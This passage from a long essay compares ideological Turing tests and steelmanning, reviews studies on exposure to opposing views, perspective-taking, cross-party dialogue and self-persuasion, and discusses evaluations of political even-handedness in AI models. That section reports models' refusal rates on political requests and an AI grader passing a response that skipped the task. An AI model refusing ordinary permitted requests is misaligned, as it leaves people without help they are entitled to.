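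The choice of pass mark also affects another finding. Before writing about Brexit or veganism, participants said what they thought of their opponents. Those whose imitations passed were more likely to say that their opponents had good reasons, and less likely to call them ignorant or immoral. On Brexit the difference was slight, with 41% of those who passed rejecting the idea that their opponents were ignorant, against 38% of those who failed. On veganism, 70% of those who passed by the absolute mark rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, against 44% of those who failed, but by the relative mark the figures were 58% and 56%.

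The larger gap is probably there because most of those who met the absolute mark on veganism were non-vegans, and vegans have more reason to think their opponents immoral. The small gap that remains could arise because understanding makes people more charitable, or because charitable people try harder to state the other side's reasons.

Participants also reported how often they read about the topic and how often they discussed it with people who disagreed. Those who did either more often were no more likely to pass, and on vaccines, those who often had such discussions were slightly less likely to pass. This seems to conflict with the experiments on blindness, in which contact mattered greatly. But people in an argument mostly hear replies to their own points, whereas blind people hear how sighted people talk about everything. The self-reports may also have been inaccurate.

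Brand and colleagues found no sign of the advantage that Caplan's reader had predicted for minorities. Vegans and vaccine refusers, both minorities in Britain, did no better than their opponents on the relative mark. Perhaps everyone hears the main arguments about vaccines and meat, whereas few sighted people ever hear how a blind person crosses a road.

Caplan's judges were supposed to detect an impostor, but the raters in this experiment only said whether they agreed with each argument. A Remainer who knew only the slogan could win many Leavers' agreement by writing that Britain should make its own laws. A Leaver with an unusual reason, such as a grievance about one fishing port, might get little agreement and still be obviously sincere. The researchers also rewrote the arguments in the first person and removed insults before anyone rated them. One writer had called the people being imitated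 "idiots" for thinking that vaccines would make them magnetic. Raters saw only a statement of the belief, so they could not catch a pretender who had revealed contempt for it.

### Democrats and Republicans

Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports an experiment in which people tried to detect impostors. In 2019, the psychologist Adam Mastroianni, working with Jason Dana and Kris Nichols, asked 902 Americans to write at least 100 words explaining why they were a Democrat or why they were a Republican. They assigned the party at random, so about half the writers had to pretend. Writers earned a bonus if most readers believed them.

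Another 746 Democrats and Republicans each read 16 statements and guessed which were real, with up to $4 for getting them right. To separate their skill from any general tendency to believe people, the researchers used a measure called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of real statements called real) − z(share of fake statements called real)

The function z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. If readers call 60% of the real statements and 60% of the fakes real, d′ is 0, and they have shown no ability to tell them apart. If they call 70% of the real statements and 50% of the fakes real, d′ is about 0.5.

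In the experiment, readers from both parties were close to chance at telling genuine statements from pretended ones (d′ was near zero). They believed too many statements, and were no more accurate with statements about their own party than with those about the other. Their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Strong partisans pretended as convincingly as moderates, and living among people from the other party made little or no difference.

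Mastroianni concludes that the parties understand each other about as well as they understand themselves. But a statistical model that Nichols built could tell real statements from fake ones about 70% of the time, so the imitations differed from real statements in ways that readers missed. Party members also had no advantage in judging their own side, which is odd because the physicists in the field in Collins's second test could see differences that most outsiders missed. 100 words may have given party members too little chance to use what they know about their party. That seems more likely than that they know nothing about it that their opponents don't.

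Results may also depend on the topic. Mastroianni notes that in *The Straw Man Effect*, Mike Yeomans found that people were bad at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare, the American health insurance reform of 2010.

An earlier study, *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (2012), suggests that Americans do have a distorted picture of their opponents. Jesse Graham, Brian Nosek and Jonathan Haidt gave 2,212 people a questionnaire about moral concerns such as compassion, fairness, loyalty and respect for authority. Participants answered as themselves or as a typical liberal or conservative would. They generally knew which concerns mattered more to which side but exaggerated the differences. Liberals were the least accurate about both groups.

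Mastroianni distrusts surveys of this kind because people may give extreme answers just to express dislike, and because researchers may choose questions they expect people to get wrong. The wish to express dislike does not fully explain what Graham, Nosek and Haidt found, because their participants also exaggerated how extreme their own side was.

That detail may explain why the two studies' results seem to conflict. If Democrats and Republicans share an exaggerated idea of the typical Republican, a Democrat who writes from that idea will sound right to Republicans. A short statement also shows only which positions a writer associates with a party, whereas the questionnaire asked how strongly people hold them. Neither study supports Krugman's claim that liberals understand conservatives better than conservatives understand them, though he was speaking partly about economists, whom neither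 study tested.

### Asking about an unrehearsed case

A reader of Mastroianni's post objected that the sentence "I am a Republican" would also pass his test, since anyone can write it, and that a paragraph is not very different. The reader thought judges should be able to ask the writer why, as they can in a real Turing test. Caplan's chat room would have allowed this, but Mastroianni's readers and Brand's raters could not ask anything. Even in the large Imitation Games, most pretenders use an online form to answer questions that members of the group wrote earlier, so nobody can press them on a weak answer.

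Judges may not catch pretenders even when they can ask questions. Mastroianni suspects they might not know what to ask, or that everyone would look suspicious under questioning. In *Who are you?* (2026), interrogators tried to tell a particular person from an impersonator. They succeeded in 17 of 30 games, which is not clearly better than chance, although a sample this small could easily hide a real ability. The games tested personal identity rather than ideology, but the result is a reason to doubt that questioning automatically exposes pretenders. The games in Granada suggest questioning works better when members of the group prepare the questions together.

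The most useful questions are probably about cases the pretender has not rehearsed, such as what Wee's vaccine-sceptic would think of the blood-pressure drug. A scientist who has only memorised the sceptic's arguments could do well in the British experiment and still answer this question wrongly. The Imitation Game comes closer to testing whether the pretender can make new judgments, because the pretender does not know the questions in advance.

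Some of what members know is hard to test with written questions. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper claiming that his earlier detections of gravitational waves matched bursts of gamma rays. The paper looked respectable, but when Collins asked physicists in the field about it, none of them had read it. They no longer thought Weber credible. Someone who had learned the field from its journals would have taken the paper seriously. Collins could fix gaps in his technical knowledge with a few emails, but it took him years to learn whom the physicists trusted.

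People who want to understand an opponent can test themselves by predicting the opponent's answers and reasons, without pretending to be anyone. Suppose Ana and Ben have agreed on how much water the dam should release in an ordinary year. Ana could write down which side channels the older fishermen would save in a drought, and why, then check her answer with them. If she names the right channels but the fishermen don't recognise the reasons, she has probably reasoned as a hydrologist would.

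## Steelmanning compared with stating the view as its holders do

Ana could also skip the fishermen's reasons, think of the best argument she can for Ben's conclusion that the dam will ruin the fishery, and answer that. This is called steelmanning, which means answering the strongest version of a position one can construct, whether or not its holders put it that way. The name reverses "straw man", a distorted version of an argument that a critic attacks because it is easy to refute.

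Skeptic Ink's *Against Steelmanning* (2018) gives the example of Jane, who opposes federal carbon offset schemes because they don't work. Mary replies as if Jane opposed government regulation in general, which is a straw man. The philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey distinguish this from a weak man, where the critic accurately reports a real but poor argument, and a hollow man, where the critic answers an argument that nobody has made. A steelman may also be an argument that nobody has made, though it is a good one.

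### Charity and Rapoport's rules

Steelmanning overlaps with the older principle of charity. In Davidson's version, an interpreter cannot work out what any speaker means unless she assumes that most of his beliefs are true and consistent by her own standards. In everyday argument, charity usually means choosing the most reasonable reading of what somebody said.

Kuhn refused to believe that Aristotle had written nonsense, and this charity led him to a better reading of "motion". Charity can also mislead. A physicist who reads Planck's "energy element" as the quantum, because that makes the early papers correct, may be crediting Planck with an idea he did not yet have.

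The American philosopher Daniel Dennett gave more detailed advice in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), in four rules that he credited to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport:

1. Restate the other person's position so clearly and fairly that he wishes he had put it that way himself.
2. List the points on which you agree, especially any that are not widely accepted.
3. Say what you have learned from him.
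4. Only then criticise.

A critic who follows these rules may improve on the other person's wording, as a steelmanner does, but that person decides whether the result is still their position.

### An argument Ben did not make

Suppose Ana finds records of 30 dams on similar rivers, 9 of which ruined the local fishery within twenty years. She knows her models of this river could be wrong, so she takes the 30% seriously and treats it as the best case for Ben's view. Ben's own argument is that the older fishermen remember the fish growing thin soon after the earlier dam went up, several years before the catch fell, and he expects the same here.

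Both arguments suggest that the dam is more dangerous than Ana thought, but different evidence would undermine them:

| New evidence | Ana's steelman | Ben's argument |
|---|---|---|
| A survey of 200 similar dams finds that 10 ruined the fishery | Much weaker, since the rate is now 5% | Almost unchanged |
| An old fisherman's logbook records thin fish ten years before the earlier dam | Almost unchanged | Much weaker |

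If the survey comes out first, Ana may say that even the strongest case for Ben's view has failed. Ben will still say 60%, because nobody has answered his argument, and Ana may conclude that he ignores evidence. If she had known his reasons, she would have looked for the logbook.

The steelman was still worth constructing. The 30 dams gave Ana a reason to raise her own estimate, and she might never have looked them up if she had only tried to reproduce Ben's view.

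### The dispute over steelmanning

Rob Bensinger's *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022) collects several years of objections to steelmanning. Bensinger accepts that steelmanning is useful for brainstorming. But he thinks people who disagree should mostly try to learn about the subject, pass each other's ideological Turing test (ITT), and look for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change someone's mind. A critic who replaces a person's mistaken belief with a more sensible one misreports what that person believes and makes the mistake harder to notice.

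Two of the people he quotes had seen others steelman their views. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in 2017 that steelman versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, said that a steelman is usually weaker than what the person being steelmanned would have said. Both men hold unusual views, so critics may misread them more often than they misread most people.

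People leave out premises that seem obvious to them or would take too long to explain. A critic who works only from what they said may therefore try to improve an argument without knowing which premises it relied on. Benny Smith, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests describing a steelman as the argument "you agree with the most" rather than the strongest one. This wording sounds less condescending and is more accurate, because the critic judges the argument's strength by her own standards.

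Yudkowsky allows some exceptions. A critic can openly offer a steelman to show what she would find plausible on her own assumptions. She can also grant a conclusion for her own reason and ask whether that is enough to move on, as long as she is ready to hear that it isn't. For example, Ana might grant that the dam is risky, citing the 30 other dams as her reason. Ben could reply that his reason matters for what comes next, because he wants the dam's operators to start releasing more water as soon as the fish look thin, which Ana's argument doesn't support.

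Bensinger objects more strongly to "charity", because people use the word both for being friendly and for describing others accurately. These aims can conflict, since an accurate account of someone's reasoning may be unflattering. People can also protect an absurd claim by accusing its critics of being uncharitable. He admits that the ambiguity can also help someone drop a false view without much embarrassment, by letting them say they meant the sensible version all along. His objection applies to charity as a rule of conversation and has little bearing on Davidson's claim about interpretation.

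Defenders of steelmanning reply that people usually argue to find out what is true, and only sometimes to find out what the other person thinks. If a criticism of a plan is flawed but a repaired version exposes a real weakness, the planner has to make the repair to learn of that weakness. Programmers routinely do this when they accept a colleague's suggestion with corrections. If critics had to pass an ideological Turing test before speaking, many who had spotted a real flaw would have to keep quiet. Learning a view well enough to pass also takes time, and someone with good reasons to reject extrasensory perception may lose little by being unable to argue for it.

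They also point out that a steelman can be useful even when it is far from the original. Suppose a man who doesn't much like dogs is feeling low, and a friend tells him to get one. Most of what she says about the joy of dogs doesn't appeal to him, but she mentions that hers lies beside her and makes the house feel less empty, so he gets a cat. He has learned something from her argument, although he still couldn't explain why she loves dogs.

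The case for steelmanning is strongest where both sides agree about what would improve an argument, as two programmers usually do. In a deep disagreement, they don't. Ana thought she was strengthening Ben's case when she replaced one remembered dam with 30 recorded ones, but by his standards she had discarded the best evidence. Bensinger's preference for the ITT therefore seems right for disputes between frameworks, at least as a starting point. Some defenders of steelmanning agree that people should understand a view before trying to improve it. Mill wanted people both to know opposing arguments "in their most plausible and persuasive form" and to hear them from those who believed them.

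### Restating a view in the critic's words

Since the critic judges how strong a steelman is, she normally writes it in her own vocabulary. This makes it a kind of translation, with the risks Kuhn described. For example, the Ptolemaic astronomer's list of six bodies gave him a claim he could understand and assess, but the claim was no longer about a kind.

Winch's account of Zande magic may have the same fault. He read the rites as expressing an attitude to misfortune. If Azande performed them to get results, he replaced their view with one that a European finds easier to respect.

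An ITT gives people a reason to use the rival's vocabulary, because those who hold the rival view notice when a word is wrong. Bensinger says he doesn't care whether a person can imitate an opponent's jargon, so long as she describes his beliefs and reasoning correctly. That standard works for slang and tone of voice, but less well for kind terms, because part of the reasoning depends on them. For example, nobody could explain why a Copernican expected Uranus to circle the Sun without using "planet" as Copernicans do.

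Sometimes, though, restating a view in different words reveals a hidden agreement. One defender of steelmanning recalls arguing for more than an hour with a religious opponent about whether free will is compatible with a determined future. At the end, the opponent said that the two must be compatible in some sense, because humans have free will and God knows everything that will happen. He had objected mainly to the scientific wording, which he found misleading. If he had tried earlier to restate the claim in religious terms, they could have spent the hour on what they disagreed about.

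Which method to use therefore depends on what a person wants to know. To understand Ben, Ana has to state his view as he would and let him correct her. To find out whether the dam is dangerous, she should consider every good argument she can find, including ones Ben has never thought of, because the dam's effect on the fish doesn't depend on who made which argument.

Finding a crux takes both steelmanning and an accurate account of the other person's view. Ana needs Ben's real reasons to predict what would change his mind, and she should check her prediction with him. Her steelman helps her find what would change her own mind. They might discover a question that matters to both, such as whether fish at other dams grew thin before their numbers fell. If so, Ana's fish counts could miss the damage until it was too late. If not, Ben would have less reason to treat thin fish as a warning.

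### AI models as writers of opposing cases

People can now ask a language model to write the other side's case, and at least one developer has adopted the ITT as a standard for the result. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says the company wants Claude to meet this standard by putting each side's case in terms "that side would recognize and support". Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published this during the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI".

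OpenAI has a similar but less specific rule in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. The rule is that a model "should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum". A model could follow this rule and still argue for a view in a way that the people who hold it would not accept as their own.

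To test its models, Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 mostly American political topics. The two prompts in a pair request the same kind of help from opposite sides, such as a persuasive essay for each party's health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the six models tested, then graded the responses on three measures:

- **Even-handedness:** whether the two responses are equally helpful, detailed and well supported.
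- **Opposing perspectives:** whether a response acknowledges the other side, for example with "however" or "although".
- **Refusals:** whether the model declines to help.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic used the same three measures in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5. That model was about as even-handed as the company's other recent models and refused 4.7% of the requests.

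None of these measures tests whether a model would pass an ITT. Suppose a model writes two essays on abortion, and both weigh costs and benefits to public health. They could be equally long, detailed and well supported, but many opponents of abortion would not recognise their view in an essay that left out the moral status of the fetus. A convincing imitation might also score badly on the measure of opposing perspectives, because committed advocates do not keep conceding points to the other side.

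Anthropic's preference for neutral terms "where possible" can also conflict with its aim of passing the ideological Turing test. In MacIntyre's example, a map reference would identify *Doire Colmcille* neutrally, but Irish speakers could not use it to make their case.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, written from perspectives ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grading model checked the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier ones. Covering only one side doesn't count as a fault when the user has requested a one-sided case, so the test provides little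 evidence of how well a model writes one.

Outside researchers have also used AI graders. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' published rules and found that OpenAI's models tended to do better at presenting varied political opinions. In Anthropic's test, two AI graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, agreed about even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But AI graders can agree with each other and still disagree with the people whose views the models describe. They can also miss plain failures. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do the requested task.

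The political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors asked users instead. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, users overwhelmingly thought some of the most popular models leaned left, and a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral. But a reader can find an answer neutral and still think it misstates her view. To test for that, developers could use the method that Brand and colleagues tried on Brexit, vaccines and veganism. They would mix a model's arguments for veganism with arguments written by vegans, and have vegans rate them without knowing which were which.

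## Whether exposure and perspective-taking soften or harden disagreement

Without becoming fluent in Ben's view, Ana can listen to what people on his side tell the public, imagine how the dam looks to him, or ask him about it. Researchers have tested all three methods, mostly on American Democrats and Republicans, but they have measured different outcomes. Ana's opinion, her feelings about her opponents and her accuracy about them can each change while the other two stay the same. For example, after an afternoon with Ben's family, she might like them more but still put the risk to the fishery at 10% and still be unable to predict which side channels they would save in a drought.

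### Following the other side on Twitter

For *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), Bail, Argyle and colleagues began in October 2017 by surveying 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They then offered a random selection from each party $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without saying what it would post. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and campaign groups on the other side. Participants rated ten policy statements before and after the month, and the researchers combined the ratings into a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative.

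Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative than those who did not. Democrats moved 0.02 points in the liberal direction, which could easily be chance. For the 53 Republicans who correctly answered every weekly question about the tweets, the estimated shift was 0.60 points. This larger figure is weak evidence that paying closer attention hardens people's views more, because the method attributes the whole difference between the groups to the people who count as compliant, so the estimate grows as the definition of compliance gets stricter.

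Bail and colleagues could not identify what caused the shift, and they warned readers not to conclude that opposing views polarise people in all settings. Prominent political figures are more polarised than ordinary voters, so the Republicans may have been reacting to elites rather than to liberal views. They may also have been reacting to seeing more political content of any kind. The last survey came at the end of the month, so the experiment cannot show whether the shift lasted.

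### The backfire effect

Earlier research on a "backfire effect" was one reason to expect hardening. In this effect, people silently argue against an unwelcome message and become more committed to their existing views. In the best-known study, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler (2010) gave people a correction about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Conservatives who read it became more convinced that Iraq had had such weapons.

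Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for the same pattern on a much larger scale. They eventually tested about 10,100 people on 52 issues, choosing polarised topics where backfire seemed most likely, and found no correction that produced it. Most people moved at least part of the way towards the facts, whatever their politics. The two researchers still acknowledged partisan reasoning, telling Poynter (2016) that people are especially happy to accept a correction when it contradicts the other party.

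These results undermine the general claim that people respond to unwelcome information by becoming more committed to their existing views, but they do not refute the Twitter experiment. Wood and Porter corrected single factual claims, whereas Bail's participants read a month of varied political messages and then gave their opinions on policy. A Republican might accept a liberal senator's figures on immigration and still end up disliking the senator's immigration policy more than before.

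### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, two American political scientists, tested much more exposure to the other side. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News, a conservative network, and little of its rivals. Their 763 participants watched Fox for an average of 14 hours a week. For four weeks before the 2020 presidential election, the researchers paid about 40% of the participants $15 an hour to watch CNN instead. Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, reports that this group averaged 5.8 hours of CNN a week. To be paid, they had to pass quizzes about the programmes, and they answered an average of 12.4 of 15 questions correctly, according to Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*.

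Three days after the payments stopped, these viewers were less likely than the unpaid group to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal ballots, and more likely to support voting by mail. They rated Donald Trump about three points lower on a "feeling thermometer", a scale from cold to warm. They were also more likely to think that Fox would not report it if Trump did something bad.

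The Fox viewers' opinions on policing, climate change and race hardly changed, and the experiment had no detectable effect on how they voted. They trusted Trump less and thought worse of Fox, but their trust in Joe Biden and their opinion of CNN did not improve. Lempinen reports that two months later, most had returned to Fox and to their earlier opinions.

Broockman and Kalla attribute the changes to "partisan coverage filtering", in which each network leaves out facts that embarrass its own side. Fox said little about how high American Covid-19 infection rates were. CNN said less than Fox about the agreements that Trump's government had brokered between Israel and two Arab states. On this account, the viewers learned facts that Fox had left out and judged them largely by the standards they already had. In Broockman's paraphrase, they still liked Trump but thought he could do a better job.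 Similarly, Ana might raise her estimate after seeing a new fish count without learning anything about how Ben thinks.

*Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of the version published in 2025, presents the result as evidence against the prediction that uncongenial news deepens division. The result conflicts with the Twitter experiment less than it seems to. A few hours of news reporting each week gives a viewer much more new information than 24 tweets a day from politicians and campaigners. Bail's scale also measured broad policy opinions, the kind that hardly changed among the Fox viewers.

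Distrust of the other side's media may be harder to shift among Republicans than among Democrats. *Partisan media effects beyond one-shot experimental designs* describes a 2022 experiment in which people used an online news portal for a week. A feed featuring the other side's outlets weakened Democrats' belief that Fox was unfair, but did not change what Republicans thought of the liberal network MSNBC.

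### Imagining another person's view

Perspective-taking means imagining how things look to another person. Most people expect it to help them understand that person. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) described some of their tests to 336 people, and about two-thirds predicted that participants who took the other person's perspective would do better.

The researchers then ran 25 experiments. Participants judged emotions from faces and postures, told real smiles from fake ones, detected lies, or predicted what a stranger or a romantic partner would like. Those told to take the other person's perspective were slightly less accurate overall than those given no such instruction, by 0.23 standard deviations. They tended to rely less on their own point of view, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate.

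The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking about it. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements, on a seven-point scale. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

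| What the predictor did | Average error, in points | Exactly right, out of 20 | Thought they got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 1.15 and 1.21 | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking raised scores a great deal, but the people who asked felt only about as confident as everyone else, and every group greatly overestimated its score. People who had asked about every statement also reported opinions somewhat closer to their partners' than did people who were free to use any strategy. The researchers suspect that some had been influenced by what they heard.

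Participants who asked for someone's opinions on half the statements improved only on that half. The researchers had chosen statements whose answers were unrelated, so knowing one answer didn't help with the next. But the beliefs in a framework are connected, so a learner who asks Ben about one side channel should be able to make a better guess about another. The experiment could not test whether asking helps in this way, though fluency in a framework depends on it.

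Couples tend to agree, so people can often predict a partner's views by assuming they match their own. Political opponents disagree by definition, so any instruction that makes Ana stop assuming Ben trusts fish counts will improve her predictions, even if she has no idea what he trusts instead. Eyal and colleagues deliberately avoided cases like this because they wanted to measure insight rather than the removal of a known error.

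Imagining an opponent's perspective can also add errors. Eyal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which negotiators who did this overestimated how selfish their opponents would be. Epley, in *Be Mindwise*, argues that taking the other side's perspective can push people in a conflict further apart. A Democrat who tries to imagine being a Republican has to start from what she already believes about Republicans, and Graham, Nosek and Haidt found that such beliefs are exaggerated.

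Perspective-taking does not reliably soften opinions either. In *Perspective Taking and Self-Persuasion*, Catapano and colleagues (2019) ran three preregistered experiments in which 2,734 people had to produce arguments against their own view, an exercise that often changes minds. Those who took the perspective of someone with the opposing view became less receptive to it and changed their attitudes less. The researchers think an argument has to fit a person's own values to persuade her. If they are right, an argument that Ben would recognise as his own may persuade Ana less than her steelman of it, though she would learn more about Ben from it.

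Tuller and colleagues (2015) reported in *Seeing the Other Side* that taking an opponent's perspective could moderate people's views when they had met that opponent in person.

### Talking to opponents

Many organisations try to reduce hostility by getting Democrats and Republicans to talk. Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired strangers from opposite parties on video calls. In their first experiment, 478 people spent about twelve minutes describing their idea of a perfect day. The researchers told only some of them beforehand that their partner supported the other party.

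Those who knew rated the other party's voters 9 degrees warmer on a feeling thermometer, enough to reverse about two decades of growing dislike between the parties. They were also more likely to think the other party's supporters respected theirs. Both effects had disappeared three months later. Even immediately after the calls, the researchers found no reliable change in policy views, support for cooperation between the parties, or willingness to vote against a candidate who violated democratic norms.

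A second experiment, with 338 people, repeated this but also had some pairs discuss what they liked about their own party and others what they disliked about the other one. The perfect-day conversations again made people warmer, but neither political topic reliably did. People who explained what they liked about their own party felt less listened to than those who talked about their perfect day. The one clear benefit of discussing the other party's flaws was that people came away thinking such conversations were more important. Their policy views also moved slightly towards the other party, but this could be chance given how many outcomes the researchers tested.

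The conversations that reduced dislike were the ones that mostly avoided the dispute. In the first experiment, only 24% of those who knew their partner's party said they had talked about politics. A Democrat could finish such a call feeling friendlier towards Republicans without learning any more about why people are Republicans.

Deep canvassing has produced longer-lasting effects. In this kind of door-to-door campaigning, a canvasser asks a voter for her views without judging them, and the two exchange personal stories. Broockman and Kalla (2016) found in *Durably Reducing Transphobia* that conversations of about ten minutes with voters in Miami reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Santoro and Broockman note that these conversations, unlike a chat between untrained strangers, include parts designed to make their effects last.

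Kalla and Broockman later tested which parts matter. In a 2020 article on attitudes to unauthorised immigrants and transgender people, they reported that canvassers who only gave arguments had no effect on voters' views of immigration. When canvassers also exchanged stories with voters, attitudes shifted by about 0.08 standard deviations, and the shift lasted at least four months. In a 2021 article, they attributed most of the effect to hearing about the experiences of someone in the group concerned, which they call perspective-getting. This fits the experiment on couples, where people also received information they could not have imagined for themselves.

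An effect of 0.08 standard deviations is very small, though a campaign may value it if it lasts. It is also an effect on the voter, whom the canvasser is trying to persuade. The canvasser asks about an unfamiliar view and listens to the answer, so she is more like someone learning a rival framework than the voter is. These experiments did not measure whether her own views changed.

### How quickly the effects fade

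*Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) combined 77 treatments from 25 published studies of hostility between American partisans. The average treatment reduced hostility by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the effect faded within two weeks. The researchers also ran two large experiments, giving people several treatments in one sitting or repeating them. They still concluded that such treatments are "not, on their own, a scalable solution" (quoted in Keskintürk, *Experiments Can't Reduce Partisan Animosity*, 2025). Westwood said in Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025) that efforts to change individuals cannot keep up while politicians and media companies profit from outrage.

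The Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* reports that the same researchers still consider genuine dialogue the most effective tool available, though they say it takes long-term investment and is hard to provide on a large scale. Santoro and Broockman's results support these caveats better than the claim that dialogue is the most effective tool, because a single conversation did not lastingly reduce hostility and had no reliable effect on it when people discussed why they disagreed.

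Hostility can also respond to different treatments than other attitudes do. One trial tested 25 treatments on 32,059 people. In the Niskanen Center's *How to reduce partisan animosity*, one of its researchers explains that correcting people's beliefs about their opponents, such as how willing those opponents were to undermine democracy, strengthened support for democratic norms the most. Greater accuracy about opponents changed an opinion here, but the researchers supplied the corrections, and participants did not have to understand why their opponents thought as they did.

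### Brief contact and fluency

These experiments lasted between a few minutes and a month, whereas Evans-Pritchard spent twenty months with the Azande, and Collins had talked with gravitational-wave physicists for several years before he could argue like one. Bail's weekly questions and Broockman and Kalla's quizzes tested whether people had paid attention to the tweets or programmes. Someone could answer every question correctly and still be unable to predict what a liberal would think about an issue that had not come up.

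It is therefore risky to infer from these results that fluency in a rival framework would either harden or soften disagreement. Bail's Republicans may have hardened because they met liberal claims without the assumptions that make them reasonable, and more learning might then have reversed the effect. But if they understood the claims well enough and disliked them, more learning would have hardened them further. It is just as hard to predict whether the effects of fluency would fade. The Fox viewers went back to a network that kept giving them new support for their old opinions. A person who has learned to reason within a framework can produce its arguments herself, so she may depend less on what she watches. However, Collins found that his knowledge went out of date once he spent less time with the physicists.

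People fluent in a rival framework are hard to study experimentally because most of them chose to become fluent. In their first experiment, Santoro and Broockman invited 4,506 people to a call lasting a few minutes, and 478 completed the steps needed to start one. Far fewer would agree to spend a year among their opponents, and those who did would probably be unusually curious or already doubt their own views.

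A better test might recruit hydrologists willing to spend a season with fishing families and send a random half of them. At the end of the season and again a year later, researchers would record each hydrologist's estimate of the risk and feelings about the families. They would also ask each hydrologist to predict the families' judgments about a river they had not discussed, because the risk estimate alone would not show whether the hydrologist had understood the families.

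## What happens to people who argue the other side

Suppose the dam's planners ask Ana to present the case against the dam at a public meeting. Preparing the speech might change her mind even if she never speaks to Ben. Psychologists call it self-persuasion when people change their own attitudes by producing arguments.

In *The Influence of Role Playing on Opinion Change* (1954), Irving Janis and Bert King studied whether arguing for an assigned view changes the speaker's own opinion. Students took turns giving a talk from a prepared outline, in favour of a view the experimenters had chosen, while other students listened. On two of the three topics, the speakers' opinions moved further than the listeners'.

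### Why arguing might change a mind

A person who has to defend a position may look mainly for reasons in its favour. If she forgets how one-sided her search was, she will overrate the position. Or she may think harder about arguments she composes than about ones she hears, and remember them better. She can also tailor them to her own beliefs, since she knows what she finds convincing.

The psychologist Leon Festinger offered a different explanation in 1957. In his theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable when they say things they don't believe, and they can relieve the discomfort by coming to believe them.

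*The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player* (Greenwald, 1969) found that opinions can shift before anyone has begun to argue. Greenwald told 50 American students that they would soon write an essay for or against specialised college education. He assigned the sides, and half the students expected to argue against their own view. They then judged whether ten statements about the issue were valid, five on each side. Greenwald scored these judgments from −10 to +10, depending on which kind of education they favoured. The table shows how far apart the scores of supporters and opponents of specialised education were. The middle row comes from 48 other students who did not expect to write anything.

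| What the students expected to do | Gap between supporters and opponents |
|---|---|
| Defend their own side | 7.95 |
| Write nothing | 5.44 |
| Argue the other side | 1.70 |

Students who expected to argue the other side accepted about as many statements from each side. Their opinions also seem to have moved towards the side they were going to defend, although nobody wrote an essay. Greenwald concluded that the task makes people judge fairly information they would normally reject. He warned that this might work only for new information, because people already have replies to familiar arguments. It may therefore not work for Ana and Ben, who have been replying to each other for years.

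Dissonance theory has had less support in recent tests. If Festinger was right, people should change their attitudes more when they feel free to refuse the essay, since they can't tell themselves that somebody made them write it. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,898 people across 39 laboratories to test this in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. Students wrote in favour of a policy they disliked, such as higher tuition fees. Their support for it rose by 1.00 point when the experimenter stressed that they could refuse, and by 0.97 when the experimenter told them to write.

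Arguing the other side changed attitudes, but having a free choice about it made no difference. Students who wrote a neutral essay also moved 0.47 points towards the policy, so almost half of the change was not caused by arguing for it. Discomfort may still play some part, because students who argued for the policy felt more conflicted than those who wrote neutral essays, whether or not they had a choice.

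### Debaters who do not choose their side

People who argue for a view usually held it already, so it is hard to tell whether arguing strengthened their belief. Debating competitions avoid this problem by assigning sides at random. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions, just before and just after each debate. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare.

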